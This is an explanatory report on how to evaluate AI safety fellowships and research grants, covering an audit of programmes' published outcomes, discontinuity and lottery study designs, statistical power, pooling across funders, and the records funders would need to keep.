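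In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes ranged from short courses to research fellowships. Programmes of this kind have received at least $70 million.

| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
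| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published its full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed the counterfactual relied on asking participants. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, was among the more open. It published a survey that 46% of alumni had answered, but the report grouped alumni who thought the programme had "possibly" made the difference with those who thought it "probably" had.

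In the same survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects participants. That is plausible, but willingness to attend unpaid is weak evidence for it, because these alumni evidently value the mentor and the training and might not have got far without them.

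The audit covers only what programmes have published. Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail, according to MATS, but has kept the results private. ML4Good, a training programme that was not one of the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### A study with existing records

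Thomas-Walters proposed a retrospective regression discontinuity study. Most of these programmes score applicants and reject a large majority, so a comparison group of narrowly rejected applicants already exists. An evaluator would take the old scores and look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Much of this is visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. She recommends that evaluators publish their definitions before they see the data and hide the admission decisions from the people who classify careers.

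This is a good plan and much cheaper than a trial, but the classification needs some care. A fellow's profile will usually mention the fellowship, so somebody would have to remove that line before the classifiers see the profile. Fellows may also have learned to describe a general machine-learning job as safety work, which is a version of the relabelling problem in research papers.

Her case for treating applicants near the cutoff as similar rests partly on a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating hardly changed between the first assessment and a later one, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two people who ended up strongest had first seemed below average. Ratings that change this much can't reliably distinguish the last person admitted from the first person rejected.

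Scores have to mean the same thing to everyone who gives them. A manager with experience of technical hiring pointed out that panel members can use one label for quite different qualities without noticing, and that definitions drift as panels change. An evaluator can check this by comparing the scores that different people gave the same application. Wide differences are mostly harmless for a discontinuity study as long as the programme followed the scores, but if staff ignored the scores because they distrusted them, there may be no cutoff.

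The cohorts are also small, with about 60 people at MATS, 30 at ARENA and 12 to 16 at LASR Labs, according to the audit. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining programmes, which would give an average effect but hide the differences between them. Combining their records would also let an evaluator see when someone who narrowly missed one fellowship got into another, and allow for this.

### Whether there is time to evaluate

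One of MATS's leaders gave the fullest reply to critics who wanted a randomised trial. He expects AI to match people at most tasks within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and a round with slightly worse fellows would waste the time of mentors who are hard to replace. The most important results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, also take another 6 to 18 months to appear, and the programme will have changed by then.

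Thomas-Walters answered that this favours her design, because a retrospective study doesn't change any cohort. A simple example supports her claim. Suppose a programme starts a cohort every six months and its work can matter for only three more years, so it has six cohorts. A retrospective study that takes three months could inform five of them, while a trial on the first cohort with 18 months of follow-up could inform three at most.

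Another critic of the audit argued that the programmes clearly work and at worst do no harm, so they should spend the money on improving instead. But if mentors' time is as scarce as MATS believes, a fellowship that changed nobody's career would do harm by wasting it. A programme also can't tell whether a change has improved it by looking only at how well its graduates do, because graduates also do better when stronger people apply.

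The objection from short timelines applies less to research grants, because funders have to reject most proposals anyway and a lottery among those that reviewers can't rank delays nobody. Waiting for outcomes is still a problem. A funder who expects the decisive period to end within five years would have little use for a five-year count of papers, and would need an earlier outcome, such as what applicants are working on a year after the decision.

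### Who picks the fellows, and how

At MATS, mentors make the final decision on who joins them. They are unpaid, and the organisation regards them as its main clients, so it cannot make them accept someone drawn at random. This is a strong practical objection to a programme-wide lottery.

A retrospective study is still possible when mentors choose their own applicants. Each mentor in effect runs a small competition, and an applicant whom one mentor ranked third might have come first with another, so a single cutoff on the programme's general score would probably show only a gradual rise in the chance of admission. The evaluator would instead need each mentor's own ranking, made before the final choice, and would compare the last person chosen with the first one left out. A mentor who can't decide between two candidates for the last place might also agree to toss a coin, since the mentor would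 lose nothing by it. Each cohort would yield only a few such pairs.

Programmes without a fixed number of places pose a different complication. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good said that it may admit the 15 out of 100 applicants who meet an absolute standard, and would have admitted 25 if 25 had met it. The cutoff then doesn't depend on how many good people applied that year.

That doesn't prevent a discontinuity design, and may even help. The design requires similar people on both sides of a line, whatever the reason for the line. A standard that stays the same from year to year is also harder to adjust for a particular applicant than one that staff set after seeing the list. Problems arise if staff record only a pass or a fail, because there is then no running variable, or if they decide who should pass and fill in the score afterwards. The ML4Good selector expects the 15th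 and 16th candidates to differ little and would like to see what happened to those just below the line.

A lottery design cannot be used when a programme applies an absolute standard and has room for everyone who passes, because nobody loses. This happened in the New Zealand rounds of 2016 and 2018. The programme could create losers only by turning away people it has room for, which would be hard to justify when places cost little.

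### The few who may matter most

The same selector raised what seems to me the most serious objection. He wrote that ML4Good runs mainly for the best three of its 15 participants, because they often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Those three were never close to rejection. A discontinuity study compares the 15th candidate with the 16th, so it would miss the program's effect on the top three, as would a lottery among borderline applicants.

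Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job on their own, so a programme may make the least difference to them. Either view could be right. Suppose the top three participants each go on to produce 40 units of useful work and the other 12 produce 5 each. The study measures a gain of 1 unit from the programme for a borderline participant, and the gain is the same for all 12.

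| Effect on each of the top three | True total for the cohort | Total if all 15 gained 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units (they would have produced 36 anyway) | 24 units | 15 units |
| 0 units (they would have produced 40 anyway) | 12 units | 15 units |

In the first row, an improvement of about 11% in three people's work is worth as much as everything the programme does for the other 12. In the second row, the borderline estimate is slightly too high. The evaluator can't tell from the study which row is true. The study's result is still the right one for deciding whether to admit a 16th person, but it is a poor guide to whether the programme should exist.

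Some testimony suggests large effects at the top. The head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has said that his organisation would not exist without MATS. This is a self-report, but people may judge this kind of yes-or-no question fairly well.

A programme could study its best applicants without rejecting any by admitting them all and using a draw to decide who starts in spring and who starts in autumn. The autumn group would serve as a comparison for six months. This would show how much sooner the fellowship gets people into the field, which MATS describes as its main purpose, but not whether the autumn group would eventually have entered the field without it. Some of the best applicants would take another offer instead of waiting, and it would be useful to know how many.

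Research funders face the same objection. *Our grantmaking process* likens the AI Risk Mitigation Fund to an investor who backs many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. Its example is an early grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of work aimed at the public. If that account is right, the grant led to a large result and Miles had poor prospects without it, a combination that Thomas-Walters thinks unlikely for fellows.

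High-risk grants may be easier to study than star fellows. A proposal that one manager loves and another doubts can receive an average score near the threshold, so a discontinuity study could include some of the riskiest proposals. But few of them succeed, and a small group of such grants could easily include no successes to average over.

### Filling a post that someone else would have filled

Thomas-Walters pointed out that a fellow who gets a safety job adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got one otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Discontinuity and lottery designs provide better comparison groups, but they address only the first condition.

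Competition for jobs can also distort the comparison. Suppose 20 just-admitted and 20 just-rejected applicants all want the same 20 posts. Without the fellowship, ten from each group would get one. With it, 14 fellows and six rejected applicants do. An evaluator comparing the two groups would report that the fellowship raised the chance of a safety job by 40 percentage points (70% against 30%), but the number of people in post is 20 either way. The fellows' chance rose by only 20 points, from 50% to 70%, and the rest of the gap comes from the rejected applicants' chance falling from 50% to 30%.

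How much this matters depends on what the field is short of. One review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and suggests that senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers are scarcer than junior researchers. If so, many fellows are competing for the same junior posts, and a placement rate overstates the gain by more than it would if many of those posts were unfilled. Programmes might still save employers money by finding and testing candidates for them, but that wouldn't show in the number of people employed.

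Evaluators also need information that only employers have. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they appoint a fellow, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help, and wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of a programme.

A research grant usually pays for work that wasn't filling a vacancy, so funding a researcher's project on monitoring AI systems doesn't take a post from anyone else. The grant can still draw on scarce resources such as experienced collaborators, and it may free another funder's money for someone else. For grants, an evaluator should therefore look for displacement mainly in other funders' award lists, and for fellowships, mainly in employers' shortlists.

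## How many applicants a study needs

A study can have a fair comparison group and still be too small to be useful. The cutoff estimate for the invented fund was 4 points with a standard error of about 16, so it could rule out neither a large benefit nor a large harm. An evaluator can predict this imprecision before collecting any data.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. The *minimum detectable effect* (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a study has an acceptable chance of detecting. The usual standard is 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and MDRC, an American social policy research organisation, uses it in its guide to regression discontinuity.

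An estimate is significant at that level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the MDE is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

Suppose N applicants enter a lottery and a share p of them win. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between winners and losers is √(1/(Np) + 1/(N(1 − p))), which simplifies to 1/√(Np(1 − p)). Adjusting for applicants' earlier work removes the part of the variation that it predicts. If that part is R², then

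MDE = 2.8 × √((1 − R²)/(N·p·(1 − p)))

Effect sizes here are in standard deviations of the outcome. In the invented fund, the safety share had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore 6 percentage points, or about 0.6 of a safety paper for someone who writes ten papers.

The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 finalists. Had it drawn those 60 by lot, the MDE would have been

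2.8 × √(1/(101 × 0.594 × 0.406)) ≈ 0.57

standard deviations, or about 17 points of safety share if the invented fund's standard deviation applies. If earlier work predicted half the variation in later work (R² = 0.5), the MDE would fall to 0.40, or 12 points. The invented fund would do worse. With 70 applicants in a draw for 30 grants, its MDE is about 20 points, five times the 4-point effect in the earlier examples.

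By the same formula, an evenly split lottery needs about 784 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 3,100. Applicants to the Swedish foundation's calls moved towards its topics by about 0.12 standard deviations, and a lottery would need nearly 2,200 people to detect a grant effect of that size.

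A study also needs more applicants when the odds of winning are uneven. If only one applicant in five wins, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 1,225 applicants, compared with 784 when half win, because the small group of winners makes the comparison less precise.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone still works on safety, the two percentages determine the variation. To detect a rise from a share a to a share b, each group needs about

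n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²

people, where m is the average of a and b. A rise from 30% to 50% requires about 93 people in each group. That is far fewer than 784 because the effect is large, equivalent to about 0.4 standard deviations. A fellowship that doubled someone's chance of entering the field would be much easier to evaluate than a grant that moved established researchers' safety share by a few points.

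N also has to account for researchers who apply in teams. If a fund makes awards to teams of three, 100 applications involve 300 researchers, but teammates win or lose together and tend to work on similar topics. If the correlation between teammates' outcomes is 0.5, the 300 researchers provide only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent ones.

### Why a cutoff takes more people

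A regression discontinuity study has to separate the effect of funding from the effect of having a high score, which is hard because the funded applicants are the ones with high scores. The score predicts much of the variation in who gets funded, and only the rest helps estimate the effect of funding. In a lottery, all of that variation helps, because the draw is unrelated to the score.

If ρ is the correlation between score and funding, the score accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in funding. This multiplies the squared standard error by 1/(1 − ρ²), so a regression discontinuity study needs a sample larger by the same factor to match a lottery's precision.

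For example, spread scores evenly from −1 to 1, fund everyone above 0, and code funding as +1 for a grant and −1 for a rejection. The covariance between score and funding is the average distance of a score from zero, which is 1/2. The scores have a variance of 1/3 and funding has a variance of 1, so

ρ² = (1/2)² ÷ (1/3) = 3/4

and the study needs 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 times as many people as a lottery. For scores that follow a bell curve with the cutoff at the mean, ρ² is 2/π, or about 0.64, and the factor is π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. Goldberger (1972), in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, found that this factor is the same whether or not the treatment helps more able people more.

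*Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (Schochet, 2008) calculates the factor for other score distributions and cutoffs. For bell-shaped scores, it falls to 2.17 if only a quarter of applicants are funded. But a lottery that funds a quarter of applicants needs a third more people than one that funds half, so the total needed for a regression discontinuity study is slightly higher than when half are funded.

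With a factor of 2.75 and no adjustment for earlier work, a cutoff study of the Alignment Project's finalists would have an MDE of roughly 0.94 standard deviations, or 28 percentage points of safety share on the invented fund's scale. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 2,150 people.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that outcomes vary linearly with the score, that a grant has the same effect at every score, and that the evaluator uses every applicant. Schochet expects the first two assumptions to give a lower bound on the factor. The third is usually false, because evaluators choose a bandwidth around the cutoff and drop everyone outside it. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, found that a cutoff design needs between 9 and 17 times as many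 schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly because of bandwidth selection. A bandwidth that excludes half the sample would by itself raise a factor of 4 to 8.

A fuzzy cutoff further increases the sample a study needs. Dividing by the jump in the probability of funding enlarges the standard error, so the required sample grows by a factor of one over the square of that jump. A jump of 50 percentage points requires four times as many applicants as a sharp cutoff, and Norway's jump of about 23 points requires about 19 times as many.

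This rule is approximate, because applicants whose funding depends on the cutoff may have better or worse outcomes than the rest. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) gives limits on the error. In an even lottery with 3,136 entrants where the draw changes funding for only half of them, the simple rule gives an MDE of 0.2 standard deviations, and the paper's limits put it between about 0.18 and 0.22. The rule is therefore accurate enough for deciding whether a study is worth starting.

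| Design | People needed to detect 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Even lottery, earlier work predicts half the variation | 392 |
| Even lottery | 784 |
| Lottery that one in five wins | 1,225 |
| Sharp cutoff at the mean, bell-shaped scores | About 2,150 |
| Sharp cutoff in the middle, evenly spread scores | About 3,140 |
| Sharp cutoff with a bandwidth (9 to 17 times a lottery) | About 7,100 to 13,300 |
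| Fuzzy cutoff with a funding jump of 0.5, bell-shaped scores | About 8,600 |

The effects of these problems multiply when they occur together. McKenzie's World Bank guide, *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, gives the example of a programme meant to raise firms' profits by 20%. A randomised trial would need 264 firms. A regression discontinuity study would need 6,568 if the cutoff were fuzzy, with the probability of funding jumping by 0.6, and the analysis were limited to firms within a bandwidth around it.

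An evaluator with a fund's real scores can get better estimates than these rules of thumb by using the free software described in *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), which calculates the MDE of a cutoff study or the sample it needs. With a few hundred past applicants, a safety fund's study will usually be able to detect only large effects.

### A trial that would take 17 years

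Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, did a similar calculation for a large public funder. They imagined a trial at a British programme that funds studies of health treatments. Staff would randomly assign each fundable application to a lottery or to the usual committee, and the trial would test whether one method benefited patients more.

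To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power, the trial would need 132 funded projects from each method, or 1,320 applications in total if a fifth of them win money. Stafford and colleagues assumed that the funder had four panels, each meeting three times a year with about 20 borderline applications per meeting. That makes about 240 a year, but they used a total of 180, so allocating the grants alone would take 7.3 years. They allowed another ten years for research to reach patients and put the first full results at about year 17.

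This trial tests whether a lottery chooses better projects than a committee, so only funded projects provide data. A study of how grants affect their recipients can also use data from unfunded applicants, so it needs far fewer people. In a lottery with the same one-in-five odds, 90% power to detect a 0.4 effect would require about 410 applicants, or a little over two years of applications at 180 a year. An evaluator of safety grants also wouldn't have to wait ten years, since research direction can change within one or two.

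Stafford and colleagues were right, though, that it is generally much harder to run experiments on what grants achieve than on the reviewing process. A funder with 100 applications and a 10% success rate gets 400 reviews to study but only ten awards. They guess that a trial might cost about £1 million, depending on the outcome. The grants would add nothing to that, because the funder would have awarded the money anyway.

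### Measuring earlier work

Good data on what applicants did before they applied is probably the cheapest way to reduce the number of applicants a study needs. If the correlation between a person's earlier and later safety share is 0.7, earlier work predicts about half the variation in the later share (0.7² = 0.49), so the study needs about half as many applicants. Schochet concluded that cutoff studies that fund or reject whole groups, such as schools, are precise enough only if the evaluator has detailed earlier data, including earlier measurements of the outcome.

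The correlation depends on how accurately the evaluator measures earlier work. Ten papers over five years are much better evidence of someone's interests than one paper from the year before the application. Those papers take some time to read and classify, but the evaluator can do it long after the decision.

Even after adjusting for applicants' earlier work, a cutoff design needs more people than a lottery, because funding still follows the score. With an R² of 0.5, the adjustment reduces the number a cutoff design needs to detect an effect of 0.2 from about 2,150 to 1,080, which is still 2.75 times what a lottery needs with the same adjustment. The adjustment helps least with newcomers. A student applying for a first fellowship may have no publications, so an evaluator would have to rely on weaker predictors such as courses taken or stated plans.

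An evaluator might also try several adjustments and report the one that gives the most impressive result. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021) makes this point about cutoff studies in general, and doubts that adjustment should become a standard expectation. Choosing the variables to adjust for before seeing the outcomes solves most of the problem.

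### Wider draws

A funder that already uses a lottery to break ties could let more applicants into it. Suppose the Alignment Project had drawn only some of its 60 winners by lot:

| Finalists in the draw | Winners drawn | MDE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.25 standard deviations |
| 60 | 30 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 60 | 0.57 |

With a draw among 20 finalists, a study could reliably detect only a very large effect. Widening the draw to 60 would make the study considerably more useful, and the board could still choose 30 grantees itself.

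These figures ignore everyone outside the draw. An evaluator could include them by fitting lines to the scores, as in a cutoff study, while the draw supplies funded and rejected people with the same score. Statisticians call this combination a *tie-breaker design*. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, compared it with a plain cutoff for evenly spread scores when half the people get the treatment. If the draw covers the middle share Δ of applicants, precision (one divided by the squared standard error) rises by a factor of

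1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

The factor is 1 with no draw, 1.24 with a draw among the middle fifth of applicants, 2.31 with a draw among the middle half, and 4 with a draw among everyone. The last figure is the same advantage that a lottery had over a cutoff above.

If grants do more good for higher-ranked applicants, a wider draw reduces the total benefit, because some of those applicants will lose to lower-ranked ones. In Owen and Varian's model this loss is proportional to the square of the draw's width, so randomising the middle half loses a quarter as much as randomising everybody and gives over 40% of the possible gain in precision. The loss depends on how much the *effect* of a grant rises with the score. If the best applicants would do excellent safety work anyway, as Thomas-Walters suspects of the best fellows, a wider draw might not reduce the benefit to the field at all.

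The formula assumes straight lines. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, found that a draw keeps its advantage over a cutoff without that assumption if the aim is to estimate the effect at more than one score, and that wider draws are more efficient. The draw also doesn't have to be in the middle. Owen and Varian calculated that when a treatment is reserved for a small group at the top, randomising only the second-best tenth of people reduces the variance of the most important estimate to about 60% of that of a comparable cutoff study.

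They also considered a chance of treatment that rises smoothly with the score, like the random threshold suggested for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. When half of applicants get the treatment, this offers no better trade-off between precision and treating the highest scorers than a 50% lottery over a suitable range of scores. The smooth version may still be easier to defend to applicants, because a higher score always improves their chances.

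### Pooling rounds and funders

Reaching 784 people would take about eight Alignment Project rounds if every finalist entered the draw, and even a second round is uncertain. Large public funders could reach that number in fewer rounds. If a third of the roughly 660 applicants in a British Academy draw win, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 0.23 standard deviations after one round and 0.13 after three. The New Zealand draws, by contrast, were about as informative as an even draw among 51 people, which gives an MDE of 0.78.

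No AI safety fund seems likely to have as many applicants as the Academy soon, so the obvious solution is to pool applicants from several funds. Stafford and colleagues recommend that funders collaborate, and Bendiscioli and colleagues call for long-term experiments across several funders. Merle Jacob, a reviewer of the Stafford paper, replied that real cases with multiple funders are rare and are complicated by differences in authority and jurisdiction. AI safety funders may find collaboration easier than national research councils do, because they are few and often support the same organisations. But they would have to agree on outcomes and definitions beforehand to avoid averaging results that measure different things.

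Pooling works less well for cutoff studies because most applicants are far from any cutoff. The replication at six funders used under 2% of its applications. A group of safety funds with 2,000 past applicants might have a few hundred close enough to a cutoff to be informative.

Grant effects also differ across pooled funds. Suppose eight funds each run a lottery in which half of 98 applicants win, for 784 applicants in all. If a grant has the same effect at every fund, the pooled MDE is 0.2 standard deviations. If the true effect varies between funds with a standard deviation of 0.15, the MDE for the average effect rises to about 0.25, because eight is a small sample of possible funds. Getting back to 0.2 would take 13 such funds. When effects vary this way, adding another fund lowers the MDE more than adding the same number of people to the existing funds.

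*Hierarchical models* handle this variation by estimating both the average effect across funds and how much the funds differ. They then pull each fund's own estimate towards the average, further if the estimate is noisy. Say one of the eight funds measures an effect of 0.5 and the average across funds is 0.1. That fund's estimate has a standard error of 0.2 and the true effects vary by 0.15, so the model gives the fund's own result a weight of

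0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.36

and estimates its effect as 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24. The fund's staff might not like this, but 0.24 is a better guess than 0.5 if the funds really are similar. If one of them trains newcomers and the rest support professors, pulling its estimate towards theirs makes little sense. With only three or four funds, the data also say very little about how much effects vary, so the answer depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions.

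Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible effects (a prior), which can include evidence from outside the study, and update it with the study's data. This stops a small study from producing absurd conclusions, but it doesn't add data. The New Zealand trial used a Bayesian model, and its intervals were still wide. A narrow prior would have made them narrower, but the extra precision would have come from the prior rather than the trial's data.

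### Longer follow-up

Waiting longer can reduce noise, because a safety share based on a few papers is unreliable. Suppose people's underlying shares have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points. If each person has published four papers, the observed shares have a standard deviation of about 33 points. With ten papers each, the standard deviation falls to about 28.5 points, and the study needs roughly a quarter fewer people.

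Waiting for applicants to publish more papers helps only if the effect lasts. In Myers's study of NIH grants, the difference in research direction between winners and losers faded within four to five years. If the effect shrank from 6 points to 4 during the wait for ten papers, the required sample would more than double, which outweighs the saving from less noisy data. Over a longer period, more losers also win other grants and more people become impossible to trace. If a fifth of applicants go missing, a study has to start with a quarter more, and the larger sample doesn't remove the bias from losing them. Measuring the outcome at one year and again at three would probably be more useful than waiting for a single late count.

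### Reading the results of a small study

Suppose that grants really do raise the outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, and that someone runs a study of 101 finalists without adjusting for earlier work:

| | Lottery | Sharp cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Chance of a significant result | 17% | 9% |
| Smallest estimate that would be significant | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Average size of significant estimates | 0.50 | 0.81 |

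Five out of six such lotteries would find no significant effect, even though the grants work. A funder who took a null result as proof of failure and closed the programme would usually be making a mistake.

Such a result should hardly change anyone's mind. Imagine a funder who thinks it equally likely that its grants have no effect and that they have an effect of 0.2. A lottery among 101 people comes out insignificant 95% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. After seeing an insignificant result, the funder should lower its belief that the grants work from 50% to

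0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.95) ≈ 47%

With 784 people, an insignificant result would lower it to about 17%.

A significant result from a small study is misleading in a different way, because it exaggerates the size of the effect. In the lottery, an estimate must be at least 0.40, twice the true effect, to be significant, and the average significant estimate is two and a half times the true effect. In the cutoff study, that average is about four times the true effect, and around one significant estimate in 17 would have the wrong sign. This happens even in honest research, because the standard error is so large that an estimate reaches significance only when chance moves it far from the true effect. If funders publish only the significant results, the literature will make grants look far more effective than they are.

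Something like this seems to have happened in political science. Stommes and colleagues collected 45 regression discontinuity studies published in three leading journals between 2009 and 2018. Of the analyses they could check, only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and 56% had that much power to detect an effect of 0.5. Yet the main results clustered just above the threshold for significance, with 14 studies within a fifth of the threshold above it and five within a fifth below it.

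When Stommes and colleagues reanalysed the data with modern methods, the estimates changed little but the standard errors grew, so many of the original studies had overstated their precision. Stommes and colleagues suspect low power combined with selective publication, but couldn't rule out that researchers had searched for significant results in other ways. Economists' cutoff studies show less of this pattern, perhaps because they more often have large administrative datasets. A study of safety grants would be more like the political scientists' election studies, with few cases and no quick way to get more.

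An evaluator should therefore calculate the MDE before looking at any outcomes, and compare it with an effect that the funder would find believable. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns that calculating power afterwards, by assuming that the true effect equals the estimate, is often unreliable. An exaggerated estimate would make the study look more powerful than it was. The MDE and the confidence interval don't have this problem.

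Stommes and colleagues advise researchers with too few cases to consider whether to do the study at all. That is good advice for anyone trying to settle the question with one fund's data. But a small lottery could be worth running if the fund commits beforehand to publishing the estimate and its standard error whatever the result, because eight studies of 98 people each can together detect an effect that any one of them would probably miss.

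## The records a funder would have to keep

Eight small funds can pool their results only if each has kept comparable records of the people it funded and the people it rejected. Outsiders can't count on finding such records even at large public funders. In *Demystifying Funding*, Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026) tried to reconstruct the decisions of UKRI's research councils from what the councils had published. One council marked winning applications by the background colour of spreadsheet cells. Another mostly used PDFs with no standard layout, and others used an online dashboard with downloads disabled. Thorne and colleagues could link only 27% of 38,862 applications to a project in UKRI's main database, mostly because that database leaves out proposals that won no money. It holds 2.6 million outcomes, such as publications and spin-out companies, but none for rejected applications. The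 councils may have better records internally.

### What each design needs

| Record | Design that needs it | What an evaluator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every application, including rejected ones | Both | Compare grantees with anyone |
| A lasting identifier | Both | Reliably find a person's later work, or notice that someone applied twice |
| Each reviewer's score before discussion | Cutoff | Check whether discussion lifted favourites over the line |
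| Final score and rank | Cutoff | Run a regression discontinuity analysis at all |
| The cutoff, who set it and when | Cutoff | Rule out a cutoff that staff chose to let someone in |
| Every exception and its reason | Cutoff, especially fuzzy | Judge whether crossing the cutoff made anyone less likely to get a grant |
| Amount offered and accepted | Both | Allow for people who declined, or estimate the effect per pound |
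| Members and odds of each draw, with the random seed | Lottery | Compare winners with losers, or verify the draw |
| Other funding received | Both | Tell an ineffective grant from displacement |

The usual identifier is an ORCID number, a free permanent number that researchers keep when they change their name or employer.

Missing scores are hard to recover years later. In the six-funder study of early-career grants, the Wellcome Trust supplied applications from 2007 onwards but had review scores only from 2012. Because so many scores were missing, the researchers reported no separate results for Wellcome from their main statistical model. The NIH's proposal to stop reporting scores to its staff would similarly harm future studies if the agency also stopped storing them.

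Funders that hold lotteries document them carefully, though mainly to answer complaints. Bendiscioli and colleagues' handbook describes how Swiss officials film someone drawing capsules from a transparent bowl and record the draw in the minutes. In New Zealand, two officials each generate random numbers in a spreadsheet and match their lists. Austrian staff ran a short program in front of the fund's board and saved lists of the winning and losing projects. The handbook's checklist advises funders to save a list of the funded projects, but an evaluator also needs to know which projects lost and what their chances were.

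The *random seed* is the number from which a program generates its random sequence. Anyone with the same seed, the same list in the same order and the same version of the software can repeat the draw. Excel's random-number function takes no seed and recalculates whenever somebody edits the sheet, so staff who use it have to save the numbers it generates. Staff could still cheat with a saved seed by trying one after another until a friend won. The fund can prevent this by committing in advance to using a number nobody yet knows as the seed, such as the result of next week's national lottery.

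### One applicant's record

In the invented fund's tie-break draw, three of the seven applicants who scored between 68 and 71 win a grant. This is the record of one of those seven:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Number 57, submitted 12 February |
| Identifier | ORCID number, in a separate file |
| Reviewers' scores before discussion | 74, 58 and 69 (average 67) |
| Final score and rank | 69, 31st of 100 |
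| Cutoff | Pay 72 and above, draw among 68–71; set on 20 April by staff who had seen scores but no names |
| Draw | Seven applicants, three grants, 43% chance each; seed 880412; came fourth |
| Exception | Funded on 9 June after a winner declined |
| Amount | £60,000 offered, £40,000 accepted |
| Other funding | £20,000 from a university, starting in September |

Applicant 57 lost the draw and got a grant only because someone else turned one down, but a public list of grantees would not show this. An evaluator with the full record counts the three people first drawn as winners, including the one who declined. Two of the three winners and one of the four losers got money, so the evaluator divides the gap in outcomes between the two groups by 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. With only the list of grantees, the evaluator would count applicant 57 as a winner and the person who declined as a loser, and the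 two groups would no longer be randomly assigned.

The reviewers' first scores averaged 67, so the discussion lifted this applicant into the draw. That doesn't bias the lottery comparison, because everyone in the draw had the same chance. In a cutoff study, it might mean that a reviewer was helping a favourite. The evaluator could check by using the average before discussion as the running variable, much as the Norwegian study used individual reviewers' grades.

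### Following up people who got nothing

Funders hear regularly from grantees but seldom from rejected applicants. The AI Security Institute, for example, normally pays Alignment Project grantees monthly after they report on milestones, and requires a final report on findings and outcomes. An evaluator who relied on such reports for grantees and on a web search for rejected applicants could find an effect where none existed. Suppose every applicant writes five safety papers, and a web search finds only four of each person's five. The grantees' reports list all five, so the grant appears to add one paper per person.

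It is better to leave the reports out of the comparison and search for everyone in the same databases, on the same day and for the same calendar years. ORCID numbers help identify people, but ORCID publication lists are a poor outcome measure because researchers largely maintain their own, and grantees may have more reason to keep theirs up to date.

In the six-funder study, the funders matched applicants to a publication database by name and affiliation. They found 97% of funded applicants and 95% of unfunded ones. If every applicant had written six papers and the evaluator counted unmatched applicants as having written none, these rates would create a false gap of only 0.12 papers per person. AI safety funders support many newcomers, who are harder to find. With match rates of 95% and 70%, the false gap would be 1.5 papers. An identifier on the application form helps an evaluator distinguish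 applicants who published nothing from those who went unmatched because they have a common name.

Public sources also miss people who do safety work in private, so a survey is worth adding if it reaches both funded and rejected applicants. The Swiss National Science Foundation set one up for applicants to its postdoctoral schemes. According to SWISSUbase's *Swiss National Science Foundation Career Tracker Cohorts (CTC)*, applicants answer a first survey after the deadline but before they hear the decision. Everyone who completes it then gets a follow-up survey each year, whether or not they won. This timing keeps the decision from affecting the first answers, and it enrols rejected applicants before they lose interest in the funder. In the first cohort, 408 applicants took part, a response rate of 91%.

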